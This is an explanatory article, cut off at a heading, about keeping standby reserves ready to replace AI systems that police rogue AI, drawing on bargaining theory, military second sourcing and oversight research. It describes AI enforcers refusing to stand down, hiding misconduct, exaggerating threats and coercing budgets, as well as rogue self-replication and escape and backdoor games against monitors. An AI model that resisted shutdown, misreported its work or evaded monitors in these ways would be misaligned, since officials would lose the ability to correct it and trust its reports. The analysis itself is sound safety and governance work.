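# Standby reserves for AI enforcement: keeping a replacement ready for the AI that polices rogue AI

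## What a standby enforcement reserve is

A standby enforcement reserve is a second means of detecting and stopping rogue AI, which its operators keep out of routine use so that it can take over if the active enforcer fails, misbehaves or leaves the job. The active enforcer is the AI system, or group of AI systems, that finds rogue AI and shuts it down day to day. Rogue AI is AI that acts outside the control of its developers and users, possibly copying itself from computer to computer. A hospital's backup generator serves a similar purpose, but an AI enforcer, unlike the power grid, might resist being replaced.

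The idea has no settled name. Researchers in AI governance, cyber-defence and incident response have each described parts of it, mostly for other purposes. Much of the case for combining those parts into a reserve is inferred from their work.

### Why AI would police AI

An attack by software can finish before a human responder has read the alert. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent*, Kott (2023) draws on a NATO-based research project to argue for software agents that run on a machine and defend it without waiting for instructions. One of his examples is a fast-moving car or a plane in flight that criminals have taken over remotely. The response has to come within seconds or less, which no human incident team can manage.

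Attackers now use AI as well. In the JADEPUFFER ransomware campaign, an AI agent (a model with tools that let it act as well as answer) diagnosed and fixed its own failed login in 31 seconds, according to Help Net Security's *Sysdig AI Defense puts runtime guardrails on AI agents* (2026). The figure comes from a security company that was launching a product against such agents, and a single case doesn't show how fast they usually are. The US government is also concerned. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reported new guidance from its cybersecurity agency in December 2026.

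Kott also expected computerised systems to multiply far faster than the experts who could defend them, and many of those systems, such as self-driving cars, have no defender on board. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of problematic AI security incidents, while the public had heard of dozens. Human staff could eventually sort through a backlog of that size, but not while the incidents are happening.

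Copying makes both difficulties worse. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica needs the model's weights (its trained numbers), the application code and the software environment in which both run. An agent that could do this, obtain computing power and evade shutdown might leave copies running after its original task ends. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this rogue replication and adds that, once the copies have spread, no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere they run.

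*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that frontier agents have already tried to copy themselves and smuggle out their own weights in controlled evaluations, but it also lists real obstacles outside the test setting. A rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its own weights, it might need specialised hardware to run, and current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. Looking further ahead, Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory described a powerful rogue AI as a new kind of threat actor, with the speed, reach and scale of software, that might be impossible to deter (*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, 2025).

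Some defences may not need to be intelligent, since a fixed cut-off may be enough to stop a runaway process. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates accidental loss of control, where systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI deliberately works against its overseers. For accidents he recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. Because an adversary adapts to its opponents, he recommends responding to one with a planned series of escalating measures, and even the mildest class includes deploying "countermeasure AI". The case for an AI enforcer is therefore strongest against an adversary.

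### The AI Leviathan

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives one of the fuller accounts of what AI enforcement might look like. It argues that competition will tend to favour selfish AI agents, and that giving each agent well-designed goals will not be enough, because agents obstruct one another and produce collective results that none of them intended. It therefore proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of cooperating AIs, assisted by humans, that restrains defectors.

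The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, whose Leviathan is a collective with a monopoly on the legitimate use of force. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm described the mechanism, which he called a reverse dominance hierarchy. He argued that early humans escaped rule by the strongest individual because the weaker ones combined against him. Hendrycks proposes that many AIs with differing objectives delegate some of their power to the coalition in exchange for protection and order. He thinks this may be the best defence against an AI that is already malicious, since laws matter little when nobody can enforce them. He wants developers to build the technical infrastructure for such cooperation before unsafe designs become hard to undo.

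His support for the proposal is analogy, and he is frank about what could go wrong:

- Power may concentrate. A coalition works only while no single agent is stronger than all the others combined, and Hendrycks points out that resources often pile up at the top. Among humans a weapon lets a weak person defeat a strong one, but there may be no comparable weapon against a robust AI.
- The members may collude against humans. Infrastructure that helps AIs cooperate against a defector would also help them cooperate against everybody else.
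- The coalition may fail as a system. It trades the risk from a single agent for risks that run through the whole group, though Hendrycks finds it plausible that a group with differing goals would still be less dangerous than one powerful AI.

To prevent collusion, he would keep the coalition dependent on humans, for example by making the AIs' ability to propagate depend on people. He doubts this would last. Humans have little to offer advanced AIs, so the dependence would be artificial, and the AIs might eventually evolve a way around it.

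### Dependence on the enforcer

A government can also come to depend on its enforcer, and a reserve is supposed to address this problem. Suppose a government hires an AI enforcer, which could be a single company's product rather than a grand coalition. The enforcer does the job well for some years, while the human analysts who used to do the work retire or change jobs and their tools go out of date. Then the government comes to distrust the enforcer, or finds it too expensive, and considers cutting its budget. Less enforcement means more rogue AI at large, and the harm falls on the people who made the cut. Knowing this, they will hesitate, even if the enforcer never threatens anyone.

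Hendrycks makes a related point about large organisations. Each department in a company has an incentive to preserve itself and to make the rest of the company dependent on it. In a scenario he calls speculative, savvy AI agents embed themselves in power grids and financial systems, which leaves people less able to switch them off. Gruetzemacher counts overdependence as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so long that they lose skills or can no longer decide collectively to turn it off. Neither author is writing about the budget of an enforcement agency, so applying their points to that case is an inference, though a small one.

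A reserve would change the outside option of the people in charge, which is what they can fall back on if they dismiss the enforcement AI. This would make a threat to dismiss it easier to believe.

### What could serve as the reserve

One candidate is a dormant or weaker AI, such as an older model or one trained only for enforcement. Kott describes a similar arrangement, in which a local agent is less capable than the remote centre that normally defends the machine. The local agent is still useful because malware may cut or fake the connection to the centre, leaving the machine without the centre's protection. Kott also asks for a clear protocol for handing responsibility over and back.

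Human-run defences are another candidate. They combine trained staff with controls that need no clever software, such as cutting a network into isolated segments or shutting off power by hand. Gruetzemacher argues for such measures on the grounds that nobody needs to outsmart a superintelligent system if physical limits constrain it.

The remaining candidate for the reserve is a rival developer's models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, improvised such a replacement in July 2026, when it used a Chinese model to analyse an intrusion after US models had refused to help.

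These options differ in coverage and independence. Coverage, written *r*, is the share of the enforcer's protective work, from 0 to 1, that the reserve could do. Independence is how far the reserve avoids sharing the enforcer's causes of failure, sources of information and commander. A human team probably has high independence but low coverage. A rival's best model probably has high coverage, but its independence is disputed.

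Any of the candidates can also be kept at different levels of readiness. Readiness is measured here by switchover time, the time from the decision to activate the reserve until it operates effectively.

- In cold standby the reserve is off. Example: an older model's weights sit on disconnected drives, and staff would have to find hardware before they could run it.
- In warm standby part of the reserve is running. Example: a small crew runs the older model on a few machines, feeds it current incident data and has a contract for more hardware.
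- In hot standby the reserve runs in parallel and can take over at once. Example: a rival's model reads every alert that the enforcer reads and drafts its own responses, which nobody carries out while the enforcer is working.

People can also form a cold reserve, such as a list of retired analysts who have agreed to return if called, or a hot one, such as a fully staffed night shift with nothing to do. If the parallel system's responses took effect every day, it would be a second active enforcer rather than a reserve.

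### Three events that call for it

An enforcer can break down if its data centre loses power, an update corrupts it, or an attacker knocks it out. An AI laboratory that loses a monitor can simply stop whatever was being monitored. Three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for laboratories in October 2026, and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that these include shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering. A public enforcer can't do the same, because rogue AI on other people's computers keeps running when the enforcer stops. Breakdown comes without notice, so it is the event that most needs a short switchover time.

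An enforcer can also misbehave, for example by ignoring some offenders, exceeding its authority or refusing an order to stop. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines the general case, a "control incident", as one in which AI agents take significant actions that compromise the limits their operator has set, without instruction from the operator or any attacker. Excluding agents hijacked by an outsider makes sense for diagnosis, but a standby reserve would have to cover them too, because a hijacked enforcer can be trusted no more than one that went wrong by itself.

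Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost all access and are doing nothing. If an enforcer failed to stand down after a real order, the reserve would have to take over enforcement and help contain the former enforcer. It would also need its own sources of information, because the enforcer's reports could not be trusted.

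The owner may also withdraw an enforcer that is working well. The developer may go bankrupt, disagree with its customer over price, or pause the model everywhere after finding a fault in it. The customer may dismiss the enforcer, which has much the same effect. These cases may come with weeks of notice, so even a cold reserve could be ready in time, but a reserve with the same owner might be lost along with the enforcer.

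### AI policing in 2026

A growing set of tools polices AI, but nearly all of them work inside one organisation, and no general AI police force exists. OpenAI has described a monitor that follows the whole course of a model's work, pauses the session if the model seems to be getting around a restriction, and alerts the user, who decides whether to go on. A later and broader OpenAI system passes suspicious activity to an automated investigator that can page staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

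Other companies can buy similar protection. Sysdig's product checks each action by an agent against the customer's policy, then allows it, holds it for approval or blocks it. If a forbidden action runs anyway, the product kills the process. Nvidia released tools in September 2026 that limit what an agent can access and monitor its requests. In IT Brew's *Can new tools help organizations lock down “rogue” AI agents?*, one security executive said the tools let people start on the problem but don't solve it. Bomey and Sabin found companies using AI to automatically detect threats, search for weaknesses and repair software, with humans still setting the goals.

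The agencies' practices address organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and compliance is voluntary. Other organisations have much less guidance. A co-founder of the security firm Mitiga complained about this gap in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. According to the article, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and about half reached an outside party. The writer sells security services, but the gap is also clear from the agencies' own statement of their audience.

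The dependence on an AI enforcer that would justify a reserve is still mostly in the future, and there is no known case of a society trying to dismiss such an enforcer and failing. If that happened, a reserve might or might not help, depending on four disputed questions: whether one cause would disable both the enforcer and the reserve, whether an unused reserve would still work when called on, who would keep paying for it while it sat idle, and who could activate it and against whom.

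## Why a replacement makes dismissal a credible threat

The main argument for a reserve is that it could improve an enforcer's behaviour even if nobody ever activates it. An enforcer that officials can't do without could do careless work, overcharge or exceed its authority at little risk to itself. A working replacement would make dismissal a credible threat. This argument is an inference from older work on bargaining, which dealt with wages, tariffs and wars.

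### Threats that people would carry out

Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling gives the example of a firm that threatens to cut its price if its competitor does. Other threats are to do something that would also hurt the threatener, such as calling a costly strike because an employer won't raise wages by a few cents. The union would have no reason to strike even after the employer refused, so the employer may ignore the threat. Schelling argues that such a threat works only if the threatener can "rearrange or display his own incentives" to show that he would go through with it.

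A threat to dismiss the only AI enforcer resembles the strike, because carrying it out would hurt the government as well. Schelling describes several ways to make such a threat believable even though carrying it out would still hurt the threatener. He can stake his reputation on it, sign a binding contract with a third party, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the damage. A legislature could try something similar by passing a law that ends the enforcer's funding as soon as an auditor finds serious misconduct. But if the enforcer offended anyway, applying the law would leave everybody unprotected, so an enforcer might reasonably expect the legislature to repeal it.

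A reserve directly reduces what the government would lose by dismissing the AI. In a similar example from Schelling, two drivers both want the right of way. The first to become fully and visibly insured should win, because he no longer has a reason to avoid a crash and the other driver knows it. With a good enough reserve, dismissal would likewise be in the government's own interest. The reserve must also be visible and in place early. Schelling points out that a show of disbelief or obstinacy helps only before the other side has committed itself. Building a reserve in the middle of a dispute would mostly show that the government doesn't have one yet.

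An enforcer can put pressure on the government as well. Schelling borrows Arthur Smithies's term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of deliberately spending an annual budget so early that the need for more money becomes urgent. An AI enforcer could do this with computing power, running computationally intensive searches in the spring and asking for more hardware in the summer while known offenders are still at large. Schelling mentions one remedy, releasing the money in instalments. A reserve would be another, since the government could refuse the request without losing all its protection.

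### What a fallback is worth in a bargain

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people should divide the gains from working together. He measured each person's gain against what that person would have if they didn't cooperate. He proved that the solution is the deal with the largest product of the two gains, provided that no other available deal would make both people better off, people in symmetrical positions gain equally, and removing deals they wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the outcome. If they can pay each other money, each makes the same profit.

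Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total and each side gets nothing without it. An equal split gives each side 50. Now suppose the customer has a fallback worth 40. If the fallback replaces zero as the customer's starting point, the customer gets 40 plus half of the remaining 60, or 70.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, consider this conventional treatment of outside options naive. In their analysis, a fallback matters only if the bargainer would actually take it. A customer who already gets 50 wouldn't leave for a fallback worth 40, so the threat to leave isn't credible and the customer still gets 50. A fallback worth 60 would raise the customer's share to 60, whereas the conventional method gives 80. Their prediction did well against the conventional one in an experiment.

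The government's bargaining position also depends on whether its fallback is available during the dispute. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) studied two reasons for bargainers to settle: impatience, and the risk that negotiations will break down. Both lead to Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, but the right starting point depends on the reason. If the sides are impatient, the starting point is what each of them has while they are still arguing. A reserve that could fill in for a few weeks while the government suspended the enforcer would therefore strengthen the government's position from the start, much as a strike fund helps a union. A reserve suitable only for permanent replacement would only limit how bad the deal could get.

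Nash assumes two highly rational people who have equal bargaining skill, know each other's preferences, and cannot affect each other without consent. The last assumption would be false for an AI with access to a country's networks. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) later extended the theory to situations in which threats play a role. But a government may still not know what its enforcer wants, so the theory is a better guide to which way a fallback shifts a bargain than to how far.

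### What an enforcer has to lose

Dismissal threatens an enforcer only if people control things it needs. An AI enforcer needs data centres, electricity, software updates and permission to watch other people's networks. If a company runs the enforcer, dismissal would cost the company revenue, so its managers have a reason to keep the customer, as any contractor would. More speculatively, an AI with goals of its own would lose the computing power it needs to pursue them.

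An enforcer with its own income, or with copies running on computers the government can't reach, would lose little from dismissal. If Hendrycks is right to doubt that AIs will stay dependent on humans, a reserve gives a government bargaining power only for a limited time.

### The dismissal condition

A small model shows how much misconduct a government would tolerate before dismissing its enforcer. Suppose officials compare a year with the enforcer to a year without it, and measure everything in the same units:

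- *V* is the value of the protection that the enforcer provides.
- *b* is the enforcer's budget.
- *h* is the harm from its misconduct.
- *r* is the reserve's coverage, from 0 to 1.
- *c* is the cost of running the reserve once it has taken over.
- *g* is the loss during switchover, while enforcement is weak.

Keeping the enforcer yields *V* − *b* − *h*. Dismissing it yields *rV* − *c* − *g*. Dismissal pays only if the second amount is larger, which means:

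*h* > (1 − *r*)*V* + *g* + *c* − *b*

The right-hand side is the most misconduct officials would tolerate. It equals the protection the reserve can't supply, plus the loss during switchover, plus the reserve's running cost, minus the budget officials save by dismissing the enforcer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the protection is worth 100 and the budget is 20. With no reserve, *r*, *c* and *g* are all zero, so the limit is 100 − 20 = 80. Officials would tolerate anything up to that limit, because even a badly behaved enforcer is better than none. If they add a reserve that covers 60 percent of the work, costs 15 to run and loses 10 during switchover, the limit falls to 40 + 10 + 15 − 20 = 45.

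An enforcer that wanted to get away with as much as possible would now keep the harm it does just below 45. Officials would be 35 better off than before, without activating the reserve. But an enforcer already doing only 30 of harm would have no reason to change. Binmore and colleagues tested this result, that a fallback matters only when someone would take it. A reserve caps misconduct, and officials who want less of it than the cap allows need other tools, such as audits and fines.

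The same condition limits what an honest enforcer can charge. If misconduct is zero, officials with no reserve would pay a budget of up to 100 rather than go without protection, while officials with a reserve would pay no more than 65.

The model leaves out the cost of keeping a reserve idle while the enforcer is still working. If the reserve runs in parallel all year and officials pay the 15 whether or not they dismiss the enforcer, the cost doesn't affect that decision, and the limit falls further, to 30. Whether to fund such a reserve at all is a separate question, because it leaves officials 15 poorer every year.

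### How good the reserve has to be

The reserve doesn't have to match the enforcer. The table varies the coverage and the loss during switchover, and keeps the other numbers from the illustration.

| Coverage of the reserve | Misconduct tolerated, switchover loss 10 | Misconduct tolerated, switchover loss 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 40% | 65 | 80 |
| 60% | 45 | 65 |
| 80% | 25 | 45 |

With a switchover loss of 10, a reserve helps only if its coverage exceeds 25 percent. A reserve with 20 percent coverage makes no difference, because the loss from activating it would exceed the protection it provides. Above 25 percent, each extra percentage point of coverage lowers the limit by one.

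Anton and Yao (1987), in *Second sourcing and the experience curve*, found that an inferior alternative can play a similar role in military procurement. They studied a government buying a new system from a developer who knows its production costs better than the government does. They worked out which contracts would lead the developer to reveal those costs while keeping the government's spending as low as possible. These contracts make it credible that the government would switch from the new system to an alternative that costs even more if the developer reveals high costs.

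A slow switchover can cancel the gain from better coverage. A reserve that covers 80 percent of the work but loses 30 during switchover produces the same limit, 45, as one that covers 60 percent and loses 10. If the 60 percent reserve lost 45 during switchover, the limit would be back at 80. But the switchover loss happens only once, while the other amounts recur every year. Officials who planned over five years would count a loss of 10 as 2 a year, which lowers the limit from 45 to 37. Officials who expected to leave office within months would have less reason to spread the loss over several years.

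Doubt about the reserve also weakens the deterrent. If officials think the reserve is as likely to fail completely as to provide 60 percent coverage, the expected coverage is 30 percent and the limit rises from 45 to 75. Most of the deterrent is then lost, even though the reserve may work perfectly.

The enforcer must also believe that the reserve works. If officials trust the reserve but the enforcer, or the company that runs it, thinks the reserve would fail, the enforcer might let misconduct reach 60. Officials would then dismiss it, causing a switchover that better information could have prevented. If the enforcer instead overrated the reserve, officials would benefit, since Schelling notes that a threatener can bluff about his own costs. A bluff is a poor basis for public safety, though, because the first real breakdown would expose it. Public exercises would be a more honest way to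 convince the enforcer, although revealing too much detail could help it sabotage the reserve.

### Evidence from second suppliers

No government is known to have used a reserve to discipline an AI enforcer. The closest evidence comes from customers who depended on one supplier and then found another. In defence procurement this is called second sourcing, and the US military has used it for missiles, engines and ammunition.

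*Back to the Future* (Letts, McGinn and Beutel, 2023) describes a case that closely resembles the dependence problem. In the late 1970s the engine of the F-15 fighter was unreliable, and the Air Force couldn't agree with its maker, Pratt & Whitney, about who should pay for the repairs. The new F-16 was going to use the same engine. General Electric had developed an alternative partly at its own expense, and the Air Force gave the company 75 percent of the initial production. The Air Force could then change the split each year according to price and performance. The arrangement reportedly saved $2–3 billion over 20 years and doubled the engines' reliability.

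Other programmes had similar results. Letts and colleagues report that some studies found second sourcing cut the lifetime costs of 14 tactical missile programmes by 20 percent. The reliability of the Navy's Tomahawk missile reportedly rose from 80 to 97 percent while two manufacturers competed for annual shares of the order. Bringing in the second manufacturer cost less than 2 percent of projected production costs. Letts and colleagues take these figures from an older report, and most of the figures compare results before and after competition began. Engines and missiles often become more reliable as manufacturers gain experience, so competition may not explain all of the improvement.

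The savings are disputed. *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990) examined pricing data for four missile programmes and found that all four had lost money by using two suppliers. Levenson (2014), in *To Compete or Not to Compete*, reports a model by the analyst Harrison in which buying from a single supplier gave the lowest range of costs, however many rounds of bidding there were. Two competitors must each pay for development, and each makes fewer units. But Harrison assumed that both firms knew the costs perfectly and could bid only a 10 percent profit, no profit or a 10 percent loss. The model therefore largely leaves out the possibility that a secure supplier lets its costs grow.

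Statistical work by the economist Thomas Lyon helps to explain why the findings conflict. In *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?* (Lyon, 2006), he used data on tactical missiles and found that the military turned to a second supplier more often after the first had shown quality problems, so a simple comparison would set troubled programmes against healthy ones. After correcting for this, he found that second suppliers reduced costs significantly. His earlier working paper, *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000), found no apparent savings for simple missiles, but lower unit costs by the seventh year for the average complex missile. Lyon left open whether the savings justified the cost of transferring the technology. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions*, a theoretical paper, found that splitting the order lowers expected costs in some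 cases when firms learn by producing and new entrants face start-up costs.

The main fear about an AI enforcer is misconduct, so the evidence on quality is probably more relevant than the evidence on price. The quality evidence is also more favourable, though it comes from fewer cases. The disagreement about savings suggests that a replacement can be a useful threat and still cost more than it saves.

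Most second suppliers also differ from a standby reserve because they deliver part of the order every year. A closer case is the US Army's decision in 2009 to reopen the competition for a family of trucks that BAE Systems was already supplying. According to the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, both BAE and its challenger Oshkosh bid below the previous price, and Oshkosh won with a bid reportedly 33 percent lower. BAE offered a better price once it could lose the whole contract, before the Army had replaced it. This is only one case, and the Heritage Foundation was using it to argue for competition, but a reserve relies on the same mechanism.

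Guaranteed work has the opposite effect. Letts and colleagues describe competitions in which the winner received 60 percent of the order or less. Some firms realised they could make higher profits by bidding high and taking the remaining 40 percent. An enforcer might likewise behave worst in the part of the work that no reserve can cover. A single figure for coverage would not show this, so officials would need to know which tasks the reserve can do, not just how many.

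Governments have often let alternative suppliers disappear. The number of US companies making tactical missiles fell from 13 to three in three decades, according to Shephard Media's *DoD urges more competition in call to shake up US defence*. The F-35 fighter was also supposed to have a choice of engines, but the budget office argued that the savings wouldn't cover the high initial costs. Letts and colleagues report that Congress had removed the funding by the 2011 budget. A government that hires an AI enforcer may therefore start with several possible replacements and have none some years later.

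### If the enforcer ignores incentives

The model assumes that an enforcer adjusts its behaviour to avoid dismissal. A company might do that, but an AI might have a fault that no threat will correct, or it might not treat dismissal as a loss. Deterrence would then fail, however good the reserve was.

The reserve would still be useful, because it lets officials dismiss a harmful enforcer sooner. Suppose the enforcer in the illustration causes 60 of harm and nothing changes its behaviour. Without a reserve, officials would keep it and end up with 100 − 20 − 60 = 20, whereas with the reserve they would dismiss it and end up with 60 − 15 − 10 = 35.

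The reserve also helps if the enforcer breaks, for example by losing its data centre. Without a replacement, the people it protected would be left unprotected. In the illustration, the reserve is worth 35 to them in that event, the same as after a dismissal. This part of the case is stronger because it does not depend on a theory of what an AI wants. But it requires the reserve to take over quickly, whereas a threat of dismissal might work even if the reserve took weeks to start.

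A cautious government could justify a reserve solely as protection against breakdown and treat any improvement in the enforcer's behaviour as an extra benefit. It would then focus mostly on switchover time and on causes that could disable both systems at once. A government worried mainly about misconduct would put more effort into showing the enforcer that it can be replaced.

### If officials don't notice the harm

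Officials can act only on the misconduct they know about. If they notice half of it, an enforcer facing a limit of 45 could cause harm of 90 before they dismissed it, leaving the country worse off than with no enforcement. The threat of dismissal might also encourage an enforcer to replace visible misconduct with kinds that are harder to detect.

Missiles are easier to judge than AI enforcers. Lyon found that the military looked for second suppliers after it had seen quality problems. The Navy can fire a Tomahawk to see whether it works, but nobody can count the rogue AI systems that an enforcer fails to report. If an enforcer ignored some offenders, its record might even look better, because it would appear to have fewer unsolved cases.

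An enforcer could also exaggerate the danger. Officials probably estimate the value of its protection partly from its own reports, so alarming reports would make dismissal look riskier. If officials in the illustration believed the protection was worth 150 instead of 100, they would tolerate up to 130 of harm without a reserve and up to 65 with one. The reserve makes exaggeration less rewarding because officials believe they would lose only 40 percent of the protection by dismissing the enforcer.

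A better replacement alone can't resolve this objection. Officials also need evidence that doesn't come from the enforcer, such as reports from victims, outside audits and planted test cases whose correct answers they already know. A hot reserve, unlike a cold one, could supply some of this evidence if it had its own sources of information, because officials could investigate whenever its findings differed from the enforcer's.

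## Dormant AI and human-run defences as a weaker reserve

The AI systems best able to replace an enforcer may also be the hardest to control. One answer is to keep a weaker reserve, such as a dormant older model or a human team, and accept that it can't do the whole job. It would only have to limit the damage for days or weeks, while engineers repaired the enforcer or prepared a better replacement.

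Research on these options has mostly concerned emergencies in which people face a rogue AI directly, without an AI enforcer. It gives a fair idea of what weaker defenders can and can't do, but it contains no direct argument for a reserve.

### What holding the line requires

A weaker reserve may be good enough for a few weeks if it keeps the number of rogue copies from growing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rogue copies increase by 10 percent a day when nobody removes any. An enforcer that removed 30 percent of them a day would more than halve their number in three days. A reserve that removed just over 9 percent a day would keep the number steady.

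The same reserve would fail against faster copying. If the copies doubled every day, it would have to remove half of them daily to stop their number from growing. A late start would also do more harm. A week without enforcement would roughly double the number of copies at 10 percent daily growth, but multiply it by 128 if they doubled daily.

A rogue AI might cause its worst damage without copying itself, for example by sabotaging a power grid once. A steady average is not enough against such a threat, because the reserve has to succeed every time.

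An older model is easier to control because people have had longer to study it and it probably has fewer of the skills it would need to deceive its testers or escape from its operators. That doesn't prove the model is trustworthy. The members of a human team can't copy themselves onto other computers, and a government already knows how to hire, supervise and dismiss them.

### AI built to fight rogue AI

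In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), of the American think tank RAND, asks what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI was spreading around the world and threatening a catastrophe. One of his options is "tool AI", meaning narrow models with little or no freedom to act on their own. He thinks it is relatively more likely to work than the other options he examined, but calls it highly speculative and has no test results.

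One kind of tool AI would deny the rogue AI computing power. Vermeer calls these programs digital vermin, a concept he credits to his colleague Edward Geist. They would spread from machine to machine and use up processing time on useless work, so that less was left for the rogue AI. He compares this to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem that another new species is taking over. He lists three requirements:

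- The vermin must be able to get into new systems and stay there. Vermeer thinks this would be practical by the time anyone needed them, since the rogue AI would presumably have the same ability.
- They must be able to change themselves fast enough to compete. He is unsure about this, because a sufficiently capable rogue AI might adapt faster and wipe them out.
- Ideally they would have a kill switch, so that people could remove them after the crisis. He treats this as optional. Stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up, and the rogue AI might find the switch and use it.

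Digital vermin would be a poor fit for a reserve whose main merit is control, because they would be self-modifying programs loose on other people's computers, possibly with no way to turn them off. Operators would also struggle to rehearse with them, since a realistic trial would mean releasing them. The idea behind them is more useful: denying a rogue AI computing power takes less intelligence than defeating it. If a data centre's owner cooperates, a person can do this by disconnecting the machines.

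The other kind of tool, hunter/killer AI, would target the rogue AI itself, searching the systems it had spread to and removing it. Hunter/killer AI too would need to get into those systems and stay there. It would have to be good enough to disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power, and it would have to stay under human control or share human aims.

Vermeer worries that nobody could build a hunter/killer AI that was both effective and under control, because an AI that has to respect limits and wait for approval may lose to one that doesn't. He considers pairing the hunter/killer with a guardrail AI to keep it in check, but this might hold it back too much.

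He counters that a rogue AI would probably have to scrounge computing power from scattered devices and fight their defences to get it, while people could give the hunter/killer AI whole data centres. If more computing power makes an AI more capable, this advantage could make up for the restraints.

That counterargument is weaker for a reserve than for the emergency Vermeer had in mind. Sometimes the rogue AI would be the former enforcer, which would start out inside the best data centres with permission to watch everybody's networks. People would have the resource advantage only after taking those data centres back. A rogue AI with stolen money might also rent computers like any other customer, at least until the rental companies noticed. Finding whole data centres for a reserve could also add a lot to its switchover time.

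Gruetzemacher is more pessimistic about the restraints. He expects that an effective hunter/killer AI would need to be about as unconstrained as its target. In Vermeer's example of a layered defence, tool AI goes in first and an internet shutdown follows. Gruetzemacher would instead start by cutting the rogue AI off from machines, networks and power, because a hunter/killer AI can't do that immediately. He would then send in the hunter/killer AI to clear out what remained.

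Gruetzemacher's order suits a weaker reserve much better. If people have already isolated the infected machines, the hunter has time to stop for approval before it deletes anything. The conflict Vermeer describes between effectiveness and control comes largely from having to act faster than the rogue AI. However, the hunter cannot reach isolated machines over a network, so people would have to load it by hand or reopen connections one at a time.

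### How often weaker AI catches stronger AI

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) provides some experimental evidence about how much a capability gap matters. The researchers paired language models of different strengths in games where one side, the Guard, tries to stop the other, the Houdini, from getting away with something. They then worked out how success in each game depends on general ability.

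They measured ability in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use. If one side's rating in a game is *d* points below the other's, its chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A player 400 points behind therefore wins about one game in 11, or 9 percent. But a gap in general ability needn't produce the same gap in a particular game. For example, being a genius doesn't make anyone better at noughts and crosses. So the researchers gave each model separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini, and compared these with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability.

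| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one secret enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The other results are poor.

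These figures are for a staged procedure and come from lines fitted to the game results. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which, if it passes, becomes the trusted checker of a stronger one still, and so on up to the target. The researchers calculated the best number of steps for each game and the chance that every step succeeds. In the games that models actually played, the weaker side sometimes did better. Even the strongest Houdinis hardly got more than half of their backdoors past the weakest Guards.

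Wargames is the closest of the four games to enforcement. The AI trying to escape (the Houdini) and its monitor (the Guard) each submitted five actions for every simulated month, and a third model narrated what happened. After five months, the narrator decided whether the Houdini had escaped. More capable Houdinis escaped about as often as less capable ones, but more capable Guards stopped more escapes. If real enforcement were like this, the reserve's own ability would matter more than how far ahead the rogue AI was. Backdoor Code is less reassuring for a weaker reserve, because Houdinis gained a lot from extra ability and Guards gained almost nothing. But the stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, not because they hid them better.

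Engels and colleagues conclude that people should look for kinds of oversight that favour the overseer from the start, and in which extra ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. This suggests giving a weaker reserve simple questions to answer. An older model may be very bad at telling whether a more capable system is lying about its intentions, but it can check whether a machine is sending data to an address that isn't on an approved list.

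The experiments have obvious limits. The researchers told the models to play a villain, and pretending to escape is much easier than escaping. The backdoors only had to get past automatic tests, so a human would have easily spotted many of them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the estimates concern gaps between models, so newer models don't automatically make the estimates better or worse.

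The staged procedure also matters for what comes after the reserve. If the reserve is meant to buy time for a better enforcer, somebody has to check that the new one is safe. An older AI helping with that check would be in the situation the table describes, with a high chance of being fooled if the new system was much stronger and had something to hide. Adding intermediate models could help, but in the calculations a single step works better where the stronger side has the advantage at equal ability.

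A weak reserve also becomes more likely to have failed the longer it is in use, so one that looks adequate for a month could be reckless to rely on for three. Engels and colleagues point out that if control faces repeated tests, and failing any of them is permanent, the chance of still being in control shrinks with each test. With a failure rate of *p* per test, the chance of surviving *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose a reserve stops 90 percent of serious attempts and faces one a week. Its chance of stopping every attempt is 66 percent over four weeks and 28 percent over 12.

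### What officials lacked in a RAND exercise

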